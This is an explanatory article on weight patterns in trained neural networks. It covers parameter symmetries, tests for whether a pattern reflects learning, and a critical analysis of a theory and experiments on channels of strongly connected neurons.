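# Emergent patterns in the weights of trained neural networks, and what they show about learned representations

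## Weights, patterns in them, and how a pattern is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are random before training. Afterwards they often show regularities, called weight patterns, that random numbers of the same size lack. Examples include chains of strong connections from input to output, horizontal bands in the last layers of image networks, small grids of numbers that look like edge detectors, and tables whose entries rise and fall periodically. Finding a weight pattern is easier than determining whether it reveals anything about what the network has learned.

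In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, the physicists de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) argue from theory that training organises a network's weights in a characteristic way whatever the data. If they are right, a striking arrangement of weights may hold no information about the data.

### Layers, weights and training

In the simplest design, the fully connected feedforward network, neurons stand in layers and each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by the weight of the connection, adds up the results together with one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed activation function. The usual choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a neuron with two inputs:

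h = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The value h is the neuron's activation for that input. The weights between two layers form a table, the weight matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron.

A network's architecture, meaning the number of layers and neurons and how they connect, does not determine which function the network computes. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It can compute logical AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true), depending only on its weights and biases.

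Training finds the weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct answers on the training examples. For every weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises when w rises a little. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way, over and over:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Optimisers such as Adam also adjust the step for each weight separately, using the history of its gradients.

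The starting values, or initialisation, have to be random. If two neurons in a layer began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical gradients at every step and stay identical. De Jong and colleagues drew each starting weight uniformly at random from between −0.05 and 0.05. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a run. With a different seed, the same network trained on the same data usually ends with different weights but similar performance.

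Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. A weight that does not help lower the loss then shrinks towards zero instead of keeping its random starting value.

Singular values summarise a whole weight matrix. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal input directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Each principal direction in this example is a single input, but in most weight matrices it is a mixture of inputs.

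### Why weights are not representations

After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A learned representation is the way those activations encode the inputs, so determining it requires some inputs as well as the weights.

If a pixel is black, coded as zero, in every image used to train a network, each weight leaving that pixel is always multiplied by zero during training. The weight's gradient is therefore also zero, so without weight decay it keeps its random starting value. These weights may be among the largest in the layer, even though they contribute nothing to any activation during training.

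Researchers often describe a representation by its geometry. They feed the network a set of inputs and compute, for each pair of inputs, the inner product of the two lists of activations. The resulting table is the representational similarity matrix. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that two networks can compute the same function and have dissimilar tables. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR by gradient descent from random starts and got six different solutions. The six fell into two families, and tables from different families were nearly uncorrelated. The two families compute different functions on inputs other than the four XOR inputs, but larger networks that computed exactly the same function everywhere could also have nearly uncorrelated tables.

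A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, but its activations still enter the table. Copying such a neuron or scaling up its incoming weights can make it dominate the geometry. Theiss and colleagues proved that, with enough spare neurons and few enough test inputs relative to the input dimension, one can bring the correlation with any reference table arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 without changing the network's function.

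That theorem concerns which networks with a single hidden layer can exist, and ordinary training may rarely produce the perverse ones. The same paper also shows that the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights share one geometry, under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet. Weight decay pushes towards small weights, so there is some reason to hope that representations are less arbitrary in practice than the theorem allows, though a real training run may not reach the exact minimum.

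### Two changes that leave the function alone

Equivalent weights do not require such constructions. Every ordinary network has them in enormous numbers, because of two symmetries.

Permutation symmetry exists because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Suppose hidden neuron A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 2, and hidden neuron B has incoming weights (0.5, 1) and outgoing weight −3. For the input (4, 2), A outputs 2 and B outputs 4, so the network's output is 2·2 − 3·4 = −8. If A and B swap positions and keep their connections, the rows of the first weight matrix swap, the entries of the second swap, and the sum becomes −3·4 + 2·2, which is still −8.

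In matrix form a two-layer network without biases is f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) sets out, a permutation matrix P, which reorders the hidden neurons, turns the weights into PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ. Then

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Some of the networks that de Jong and colleagues trained had ten hidden layers of ten neurons, so each has about 4 × 10⁶⁵ arrangements that compute the same function.

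Rescaling symmetry holds for ReLU and closely related activation functions. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weight 0.1, outgoing weight 10 and no bias turns an input of 5 into an activation of 0.5 and contributes 5 to the next layer. If both weights are 1, the activation is 5 and the contribution is still 5. Negative inputs give zero in both cases. The activation changes tenfold, so rescaling alters the representation as well as the weights, whereas reordering neurons leaves the similarity table unchanged.

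Activation functions such as tanh do not have this property, but reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh neuron changes nothing in the network's output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys similar symmetries in other architectures. Batch normalisation brings a neuron's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples, so multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number has no effect, even if the outgoing weights stay the same. In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, two matrices known as query and key affect the output only through their product, so one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them. This allows far more changes than reordering does, and a single entry of either matrix therefore means very little.

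ReLU networks have further redundancies. For example, a dead neuron outputs zero on every training input, so its weights receive no gradient, and many different values for those weights would give the same output on those inputs.

### How arbitrary is the scale?

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Their scale is less so, because gradient descent can change equivalent networks in different ways, as Zhao and colleagues stress. Let a be the incoming weight of the ReLU neuron above and b its outgoing weight, so that for positive inputs only the product ab matters. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that product, then a has gradient gb and b has gradient ga. The pairs (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both have product 1, so they give the same function. With g = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step takes the first pair to (0.99, 0.99), with product about 0.98, and the second to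 (0, 9.999), with product zero, so the two networks now compute quite different functions.

The formulas also imply that, in the limit of very small steps, a² − b² never changes, because its rate of change is −2agb + 2bga, which is zero. In ReLU networks generally, such training preserves, for each neuron, the difference between the squared size of its incoming weights and that of its outgoing weights. The scales of the trained weights therefore keep a trace of the initialisation, unless weight decay is used. Weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially, so the two squared sizes move towards being equal. For a given product of the two weights, this is where the sum of squares is smallest (2 for the pair (1, 1), against 100.01 for the pair (0.1, 10)).

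So a picture of a weight matrix depends on the arbitrary order of the neurons, and partly on scales that the network's function does not determine. In their snapshots of training, de Jong and colleagues sorted the neurons of each layer by how strongly they were connected at the end. That is a sensible choice, but sorting creates visual order by itself. Sorting an untrained layer by total incoming weight produces a picture that shades smoothly from dark to light, even though the weights are random.

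Weight patterns can be described with numbers instead of pictures, and some of these numbers are more robust than others. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping the rows leaves these values unchanged, but multiplying the original first row by ten changes them to 30 and 1. Nodal connectivity, which is a neuron's share of its layer's incoming absolute weight times its share of the outgoing absolute weight, also stays the same under reordering but not under rescaling.

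### Where a pattern can come from

Weights reflect the architecture and the dynamics of optimisation as well as knowledge of the task, as Han, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026). A pattern in the weights may therefore come from the data, the architecture, or the combination of initialisation and optimiser.

Only a pattern that depends on the data can support a claim about what the network learned from the data. A pattern that would appear with any data set may still explain why training succeeds or fails, or show which connections one could delete.

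A pattern can have more than one of these sources, however. Suppose every training image has a black border. Without weight decay, the weights from the border pixels keep their random starting values, so a picture of the first layer shows nothing special there. With weight decay, those weights shrink towards zero and the picture shows a blank frame. The frame reflects a real property of the data but is visible only because of the optimiser, so both cause it.

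### Five tests

The same five tests apply to every pattern, from stripes to spectra:

1. Does the pattern survive reordering and rescaling?
2. Is it absent from untrained, shuffled or random weights?
3. Which changes of data, architecture or optimiser alter it?
4. Does removing or imposing it change the network's behaviour?
5. Does it predict anything about activations or inputs?

The safest way to handle reordering is to measure something that does not depend on order. If sorting is unavoidable, the investigator should fix the rule in advance and sort the comparison weights by the same rule. To handle rescaling, the investigator can put each network in a standard form before looking for the pattern, for instance by balancing every neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues describe algorithms that do this balancing, although these were designed to speed up training.

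The comparison weights are the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. Untrained weights, taken from the same network before its first training step, show whether training produced the pattern. De Jong and colleagues used this baseline. Shuffled weights are the trained weights put back into the matrix at random positions, so they keep exactly the same values, including any unusually large ones, and lose only their arrangement. Unlike reordering whole neurons, shuffling individual weights destroys the function the network computes. Random weights are newly drawn from a simple distribution. Their advantage is that the expected result can sometimes be calculated exactly, as it can for the singular values of large random matrices.

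Chance produces more structure than one might expect. In a layer of ten neurons with ten incoming weights each, suppose that ten of the hundred weights are large. Each neuron receives one large weight on average, but if the large weights are placed at random, a given neuron has a 6 per cent chance of receiving three or more. A network with ten such layers will therefore have about six of these apparent hubs by chance. An untrained baseline might contain no large weights, so the hubs would look like a learned pattern. A shuffled baseline would contain about as many hubs as the trained network, and the only remaining finding would be that training makes some weights large. Biologists already treat a recurring wiring motif as meaningful only if it occurs more often than in a suitable random graph, and *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* recommends the same standard for architectures.

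An experimenter can find out what a pattern depends on by changing one part of the training at a time, such as using a different data set or scrambling the labels on the same inputs, and checking whether the pattern persists. A pattern that persists with scrambled labels cannot depend on the relation between inputs and labels, though it may still depend on the inputs. Repeating each run with several random seeds guards against mistaking a chance result in one network for a general pattern.

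In an ablation, researchers remove a component or pattern from a network and measure how its behaviour changes. Deleting any large set of weights does damage, so they need to compare the result with deleting the same number of weights of similar magnitude elsewhere. Greater damage from the ablation is evidence that the component or pattern matters. If the damage is no greater, it may still matter, because other neurons may do the same job. Researchers can also build a pattern into the initial weights and test whether the network then trains faster or better.

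Prediction is the most direct test of what a weight pattern shows about representations. The investigator uses the pattern alone to predict how neurons will respond or which inputs will excite them, then checks the prediction against real activations. The prediction may fail, since function and geometry can diverge widely in the networks of Theiss and colleagues. Even a pattern that easily passes the baseline test may be useless for predicting activations, in which case it is a real effect of training but does not show what the network represents.

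### What "emergent" means

De Jong and colleagues call their weight patterns emergent in the physicist's sense, meaning large-scale order that nobody wrote into the local rules. Anderson (1972) gave the classic statement of this idea in *More Is Different*, arguing that knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to reconstruct how large collections of particles behave. His outstanding example is the crystal. The laws governing its atoms are the same at every point in space, but the atoms settle into a lattice that fills some places and leaves others empty, so the crystal has less symmetry than the laws.

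A layer of neurons is a fair parallel. Gradient descent treats all neurons in a fully connected layer alike, which is permutation symmetry again, and at the start they differ only by small random amounts. If training then makes a few of them strong and the rest weak, the layer has acquired an order that is not in the update rule. The parallel is limited because an atom interacts mainly with its neighbours, whereas the gradient of a single weight depends on the rest of the network through the loss, so the "local" rule is not strictly local.

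Definitions of emergence vary even within physics. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, solid gold is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. Self-organisation and sudden jumps often accompany emergence, but he notes that nobody has established that they are necessary or sufficient for it.

In much writing about language models, "emergence" has come to mean a sudden jump in ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also traces the idea back to Anderson, but it covers abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) recount a well-known example in which a model with 6 billion parameters (weights and biases) got 1 per cent of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8 per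 cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Researchers dispute how abrupt such jumps are, since some become gradual when a more continuous measure replaces all-or-nothing scoring. These jumps are changes in test scores across models of different sizes, whereas a weight pattern is a feature of a single network and may form gradually and give the network no new ability.

Krakauer and colleagues want "emergent" to be used more strictly. They require a new, simpler description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, but they don't require abruptness. They also distinguish emergence in physics and chemistry, where complex order comes from simple parts following simple rules, from emergence in systems that learn. In those systems, structure comes from a rich environment, and "trained" or "learned" is often the plainer word. By that distinction, a periodic pattern in a table of weights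 that mirrors the arithmetic in the training data is something the network learned. De Jong and colleagues make the bolder claim that their pattern comes from the training dynamics whatever the data contain.

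## Channels of strongly connected neurons: the theory of how they form

De Jong, Meigel and Rulands start from the gradient descent rule for a single weight and derive an equation for whole neurons. From this they argue that the neurons in a layer cannot stay equally strong. First, a few neurons in each layer become stronger than the rest and form a channel, a chain of strongly connected neurons running from input to output. Later, the channel becomes alternately narrower and wider from one layer to the next.

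The paper is a preprint from January 2025, revised that April. De Jong's page at LMU Munich lists it as submitted for publication. Most of the derivation is in the supplement. The calculation gives a good reason why neurons with strong incoming weights also have strong outgoing weights, but it does much less to explain why some neurons develop stronger weights than others.

### The output as a sum over paths

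A path through a network picks one input and then one neuron in each later layer, up to the output. In a ReLU network without biases and with a single linear output, the output ŷ is exactly

ŷ = Σ x · A · w⁽¹⁾w⁽²⁾…w⁽ᴴ⁾

The sum runs over all paths. For each path, x is the input where it begins, the w's are the H weights along it, and A is 1 if every neuron on it is switched on and 0 otherwise. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) had used the same formula to compare a network's loss with the energy of a disordered magnet.

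In the earlier example network, hidden neuron A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 2, and B has incoming weights (0.5, 1) and outgoing weight −3. For the input (4, 2), the two paths through A contribute 4·1·2 = 8 and 2·(−1)·2 = −4, and the two through B contribute 4·0.5·(−3) = −6 and 2·1·(−3) = −6. The total is −8, as before. For the input (1, 2), neuron A receives −1 and switches off, so its paths contribute nothing and the output is −7.5.

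The formula separates the weights from the on/off switching. It also gives the network something like a spatial direction. The layers have a natural order, which the neurons within a layer lack, and every path follows that order from input to output.

With squared error, the step that gradient descent takes for a weight w on one training example is

Δw = η (y − ŷ) · Σ x · (product of the other weights on the path)

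where the sum now covers only the active paths that use w. The switches A count as constants, because they change only when a neuron's total input is exactly zero. If no active path uses w for any example, the gradient is zero, which is the case of the dead neuron.

### Which weights influence each other

Two weights directly affect each other's steps if some path contains both. Suppose every layer has N = 10 neurons. Of the paths that contain the weight from neuron a to neuron b, a tenth also contain the weight from b to neuron c, because a path can continue from b to any of the ten neurons in the next layer. Only a hundredth contain a given weight further along, from neuron d to neuron e, because the path must pass through both d and e. If all the weights have similar sizes, connected weights in adjacent layers are therefore coupled about N times more strongly than weights further apart.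 No path contains two weights in the same layer, or two weights in adjacent layers that do not share a neuron, so these pairs interact only through the shared error y − ŷ.

De Jong and colleagues conclude that nearest neighbours dominate the dynamics, which is true of competition within a layer. Distant layers affect all the neurons of a nearly uniform layer about equally, whereas neuron b's outgoing weights affect its own incoming weights in particular. The factor of N alone does not establish the conclusion, because a distant layer has N² weights, while only N of the weights in an adjacent layer connect to a given weight. Every path uses exactly one weight from each layer, so raising all the weights of any other layer by 1 per cent raises the given weight's gradient by 1 per cent, at any distance.

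### Nodal connectivity and the growth equation

To describe neurons instead of single weights, de Jong and colleagues use nodal connectivity. With Ω_in and Ω_out for a neuron's shares of its layer's incoming and outgoing absolute weight, it is

r = Ω_in · Ω_out

A neuron with 40 per cent of the incoming weight and 30 per cent of the outgoing weight has r = 0.12. If all N neurons are equally strong, each has r = 1/N², which is 0.01 in a layer of ten. The maximum value of r is 1. The definition uses absolute values because a large negative weight may matter as much as a large positive one.

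The exact gradient involves the whole network, so De Jong and colleagues simplify it by assuming that, near the start of training, everything on the paths except the adjacent weights adds up to one positive constant, the same for every pair of neurons. The step for the weight from neuron j to neuron k is then proportional to the sum of the weights into j times the sum of the weights out of k. A neuron's outgoing weights therefore grow in proportion to its incoming weights, and vice versa.

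Shares sum to one, so a neuron's share rises only if its weights grow faster than the layer's total. For the outgoing share this gives

dΩ_out,j/dt = c_jᴿ Ω_in,j − Ω_out,j Σ c_iᴿ Ω_in,i

with a mirror-image equation for the incoming share. The growth rate c_jᴿ collects the factors left over, including how far the positive and negative weights of neuron j cancel. The last step is to replace both shares by √r. Adding the two growth rates of each neuron into a single c_j then gives the central equation of the paper:

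dr_j/dt = c_j r_j(1 − √r_j) − r_j Σ(i≠j) c_i √r_i

The first term is the neuron's own growth, which slows as its share approaches one. The second is the reduction caused by the growth of the other neurons. With equal rates c and r = 1/N² everywhere, the first term is c(1 − 1/N)/N² and the second is (N − 1)c/N³. These are equal, so the uniform layer is a fixed point.

Moving the i = j part of the loss into the sum makes the equation easier to read:

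dr_j/dt = r_j (c_j − Σ c_i √r_i)

Each √r stands for a share, so the √r's sum to 1, and Σ c_i √r_i is the average growth rate in the layer, weighted by share. A neuron's share grows if its rate is above this average and shrinks if it is below. This equation has the same form as the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to model competing types in a population.

### A layer of four neurons

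To illustrate the equation with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose the four neurons in a layer start with equal shares of 0.25 and have constant rates of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. Each √r_j is then proportional to e^(c_j t/2). At t = 10 the four exponentials are about 403, 148, 148 and 55, and dividing each by their sum gives the neurons' shares.

| Time | √r, rate 1.2 | √r, rate 1.0 (each of two) | √r, rate 0.8 |
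|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

A 20 per cent difference in growth rate is enough for one neuron to take over the layer. The same would happen with any constant rates unless two neurons tied exactly for the highest. But De Jong and colleagues report a two-peaked distribution of connectivity in trained networks, with a group of strongly connected neurons and a group of weakly connected ones. Under their equation, a strong group can exist only temporarily, before one neuron takes over. If the group persists, something outside the equation must stop the competition. The most obvious candidate is the prediction error, which multiplies every rate and shrinks as the network learns.

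### Is the uniform layer unstable?

In the example the rates differed from the start. Now let them be equal and let only the shares differ, say 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average rate is then c, each neuron's rate is also c, and nothing changes. The same is true of any other division of the weight. De Jong and colleagues' own first-order calculation agrees. For a small deviation δr_j from the uniform layer and small differences δc_j between the rates, they obtain

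dδr_j/dt = (δc_j − ⟨δc⟩)/N² − ½ c⟨δr⟩

where the angle brackets are averages over the layer. The average ⟨δr⟩ is close to zero, because one neuron's gain is another's loss. Nothing on the right lets δr_j enlarge itself.

Physicists usually call a state unstable when a small disturbance drives its own growth. In this theory, a small disturbance to a uniform layer neither grows nor shrinks by itself, like a ball pushed to a new spot on a level table. The equation does show that a uniform layer will not last if the rates differ persistently, but the theory assumes those differences rather than deriving them. Calling this an instability therefore overstates the result, which matters because the comparison with condensed matter physics depends on order arising spontaneously.

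The theory is motivated by a feedback loop in which a large weight enlarges its neighbours, which in turn enlarge it. This loop multiplies the weights of all neurons by the same factor, so it does not change their relative sizes. For example, two neurons whose weights total 1.0 and 1.1 grow to 10 and 11. The stronger neuron increases its share of the total weight only if its growth is more than proportional to its size.

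### Why incoming and outgoing weights match

Replacing both shares with √r requires Ω_in ≈ Ω_out. De Jong and colleagues justify this approximation by noting that the two shares fall almost on a straight line in their trained networks. But the theory is meant to explain that correlation, among other facts, so the argument as it stands is circular.

The circle can be broken using the two share equations above. With equal rates c they become

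dΩ_out/dt = c(Ω_in − Ω_out) and dΩ_in/dt = c(Ω_out − Ω_in)

The gap between a neuron's shares of the incoming and outgoing weight shrinks exponentially, while their average stays constant. A neuron that starts with 0.3 of the incoming weight and 0.1 of the outgoing weight ends with 0.2 of each. The correlation between incoming and outgoing weights therefore follows mathematically from the mutual growth of connected weights, provided that the growth rates are positive and similar.

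The correlation between neurons' incoming and outgoing weights may also arise without competition. Very small gradient steps preserve the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so the two sizes nearly match once both have grown far beyond their starting values. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) describes this as the automatic balancing of layers. Many networks should therefore show a strong correlation, whether or not they have channels.

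### Could the coupling between layers supply the feedback?

In principle depth can make growth more than proportional. Imagine two chains that are completely separate, each neuron having one connection in and one out, and let all the weights in a chain equal s. The gradient of each weight is the product of the others, so with H weights in the chain, and as long as the error hardly changes, ds/dt = s^(H−1) in suitable units. Start one chain at 0.11 and the other at 0.10, and wait until the stronger reaches 1:

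- With two weights per chain, the weaker one reaches 0.91, so the ratio is still 1.1.
- With three, it reaches 0.52.
- With eleven, as in a network with ten hidden layers, it reaches only 0.106.

So a 10 per cent head start can decide the outcome in a deep enough network of separate chains, but a fully connected network has no separate chains. Each strong neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, including the weak ones, so its advantage spreads out. When de Jong and colleagues add the coupling between layers to their equation and again keep only first-order terms, the contributions of the neighbouring layers cancel. This happens because every neuron in a uniform layer has the same neighbours and connects to them in the same way. They take the cancellation as evidence that channels form first and the coupling acts later. It also means the coupling cannot start the channels. The coupling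 might sharpen them once some pairs of neurons are more strongly connected than others, or once different inputs activate different neurons, but the supplement does not derive this.

Results on related networks give the theory some support. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) proves theorems about networks trained from very small initial weights. In the feedforward ones, the weights form a sparse pattern while they are all still close to zero. The pattern persists as they grow, at least until training reaches the next saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. This family of networks therefore does have a selection mechanism. However, the proof does not cover ReLU, whose gradient jumps at zero, so it cannot be applied directly to the theory of channels.

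### The amplitude and its supposed alternation

For the second stage, de Jong and colleagues sum up each layer in one number, the amplitude

a = N Σ r

If k neurons share all the weight equally, each has r = 1/k² and the amplitude a is N/k. In a layer of ten neurons, a = 1 means that all ten share the weight equally, a = 5 means that two carry all of it, and a = 10 means that one does. A larger amplitude therefore means a narrower channel. In the four-neuron example, a rises from 1 to about 1.5 at t = 10 and 3.7 at t = 40.

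Apart from a constant factor, the leading term of their equation for layer l is

da_l/dt ≈ a_l (1 − √a_l)(cᴿ√a_(l+1) + cᴸ√a_(l−1))

Since a is at least 1, the leading term is never positive, and it is more negative when the neighbouring amplitudes are large. De Jong and colleagues interpret this as inhibition, in which a layer whose weight is concentrated in a few neurons pushes the adjacent layers to spread theirs more evenly. The amplitude should then tend to rise and fall from layer to layer. On its own, the leading term would return every layer to a = 1, so any growth in amplitude has to come from further terms, which depend on differences between individual neurons.

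This step has a more serious problem than the earlier ones. Summing the growth equation over a layer with equal rates gives a factor of 1 − Σ√r, which is zero because the √r's sum to 1. De Jong and colleagues get 1 − √a because they replace each √r with the square root of the layer's average r. That is correct only if all the neurons are equal, in which case a = 1 and the factor is zero anyway. In the four-neuron layer at t = 10, the √r's still sum to 1, but √a is about 1.21. If the rates became equal at that moment, the growth equation would leave every neuron unchanged, but the amplitude equation would decrease the value of a.

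The approximation discards second-order terms that are as large as the inhibition it keeps. Letting the incoming and outgoing shares differ does not restore the inhibition, because Σ√r is then less than 1 and the factor becomes positive. The inhibition therefore appears to be a by-product of the approximation, and an alternating amplitude in trained networks would need another explanation.

### Testing the assumptions

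The theory requires small initial weights. De Jong and colleagues estimate that in a network with 10¹⁰ paths of ten weights each, all of about 0.01, the output is at most about 10¹⁰ · (10⁻²)¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. The weights must grow a great deal to produce an output of about 1. Because a large negative weight tends to switch off the neuron it feeds, they conclude that weights grow in the positive direction on average. They state that this conclusion depends on the scale of the initialisation. A common choice for ReLU layers is a variance of 2/N, which for ten neurons means a standard deviation of about 0.45, whereas their own starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.03. With the larger scale, the output is not tiny at the start, so the weights do not generally need to grow.

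Even with small weights, the assumption that neurons have near-equal positive rates is doubtful at first. A neuron's rate depends on the sum of its incoming weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. For ten weights drawn symmetrically around zero, this ratio is typically about 0.4 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The rates can become similar only after most of the weights have turned positive, and by then the layer may no longer be uniform.

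Still, the training setup in the experiments favoured positive weights. Each network had one linear output, trained with squared error to predict a target that was never negative: a cluster number from 1 to 11, a digit, a wine score or a house price. If the targets were not recentred, almost every error y − ŷ is positive early in training, because the output starts near zero. ReLU activations are never negative, so gradient descent raises the weight from every active neuron to the output, and weights in earlier layers can then rise too. But this effect depends partly on the labels. The errors would have both signs if the targets were centred on zero, or if the network were an ordinary classifier with one output per class, where the correct output has to rise while the others fall. Retraining on centred targets would be a simple test of the theory.

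The theory also leaves out biases, each of which would add new paths to the path formula, starting at its neuron. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that bias-free feedforward ReLU networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. Biases generally destroy this property. The networks that de Jong and colleagues trained did have biases, drawn from the same range as the weights. With inputs of about 1, the signals reaching a neuron from the second hidden layer onwards typically add up to less than 0.01, while its bias can be as large as 0.05. The sign of the bias therefore usually decides whether the neuron is on, and about half the neurons in these layers start switched off for every input. This conflicts with the assumption that all paths are equally likely to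 be active. It also offers a rival explanation of the channels, because neurons that are always off receive no gradient and stay weak while the others grow.

The derivation also uses plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which removes much of the proportional growth that the theory depends on. At de Jong and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, a weight can also cross the whole range of starting values in about ten steps, so the nearly uniform stage may be very short.

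De Jong and colleagues expect their results to carry over to convolutional networks, which are fully connected networks with most connections missing, and to activation functions such as tanh that one can approximate with straight pieces. For tanh they suggest three pieces with the values −1, x and 1. They present this extension as available in the main text, but in the supplement they say only that it should be possible. The path formula for such functions, given in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), includes additional sums over paths that begin in hidden layers. These sums act like biases, so they create the same difficulty for the extension.

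The theory uses a constant to stand in for the rest of the network, and this assumption matters most for what the pattern can reveal about learning. The training data enter the exact gradient through the inputs, the on/off pattern of the neurons and the errors. Replacing their combined effect with the same number for every pair of neurons removes any way for the data to favour one neuron over another. Choromanska and colleagues simplified the on/off pattern in a similar way, giving every path the same independent chance of being active, and called some of their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". The equation of de Jong and colleagues describes how connectivity would change if the data did not distinguish between neurons. It cannot show whether they do, which only experiments that change the data can settle.

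## Channels of strongly connected neurons: the measurements and what they show

De Jong and colleagues tested their theory on small networks that each predict a single number. The first version of the preprint covers three data sets, with 100 networks for each. The revised version adds a fourth and has 500 networks for each. The figures include only networks with test accuracy above the median, to leave out the ones that failed to learn. This selection matters because the failed networks mostly lack channels.

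| Data set | What the network predicts | Neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clusters | Which of 11 clusters a point belongs to, from 10 coordinates | 10 |
| MNIST | The digit in a handwritten image | 10 |
| Wine quality | A quality score | 11 |
| California housing | The price of a house, from 8 features | 8 |

Every network has ten hidden layers of the width shown. The MNIST networks also have two wider layers at the front, with 128 and 32 neurons, to reduce the image. Training uses batches of 256 examples.

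The cluster data set has 4,000 training points, so one pass through it takes 16 steps. De Jong and colleagues saved the weights after each pass. Since a weight can cross the range of starting values in about ten steps, the layers may have left the nearly uniform state before the first saved snapshot. The snapshots show a channel forming within 21 passes, which confirms the predicted outcome but provides little evidence about the mechanism.

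### Incoming and outgoing weights match

In an untrained network, a neuron's share of the incoming weight is unrelated to its share of the outgoing weight, because the two sets of weights are drawn independently at random. After training, the two shares nearly match. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would destroy this relation, so the match is a real effect of training.

However, rescaling does not preserve this match between incoming and outgoing weights. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose weights are all 1. Each neuron has half the incoming weight and half the outgoing weight, so each has a nodal connectivity r of 0.25. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the network's function unchanged. But that neuron now has four fifths of the incoming weight and one fifth of the outgoing weight, while the second neuron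 has the reverse, and r falls to 0.16 for both.

Rescaling can also make each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal in size in any ReLU network, even an untrained one, without changing the function the network computes. So the match is evidence about how the network was trained, but not about that function. The division of neurons into strong and weak ones is more interesting, because balancing every neuron this way does not in general remove it.

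### Dead neurons as an explanation

A neuron that is dead from the start receives no gradient, so its incoming and outgoing weights stay at their small initial values while the weights between active neurons grow. De Jong and colleagues mention in their supplement that such weights stay constant, but they do not use this to explain the channels.

The effect could be large. Suppose five of the ten neurons in every layer are active, the weights between active neurons have grown to about 1, and all other weights still average 0.025 in size. Each active neuron then has about 19 per cent of its layer's incoming weight and the same share of its outgoing weight, while each dead neuron has about 1 per cent of each. Even if the active neurons' two shares varied independently, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the correlation between the two shares across all ten neurons would be about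 0.87, so the layer would look like a channel even without any competition between neurons.

These numbers are illustrative but plausible, since about half the neurons in most layers begin switched off for every input. Some of these may revive as the signals from earlier layers grow, and other neurons may die later, after their weights have grown. Counting the dead neurons at the end of training would be easy and would show how much of the pattern they explain.

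### Weight balance as an explanation

The match could also arise among active neurons through the automatic balancing that *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* describes. Very small gradient steps preserve the difference between the squared sizes of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

For a neuron with ten incoming and ten outgoing weights, all initially drawn from between −0.05 and 0.05, the squared sizes of the two sets typically differ by about 0.003. If the squared size of the incoming weights grows to 1, that of the outgoing weights must end up between about 0.997 and 1.003, however strong or weak the other neurons are. With starting weights between −1 and 1, the typical difference is 400 times larger, about 1.3, so the two sets can remain quite unequal.

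Adam does not conserve this difference exactly, because it scales each weight's step separately, but it may still produce a rough match. Its first step moves every weight with a clearly nonzero gradient by about the same amount, so an active neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start to move at about the same speed.

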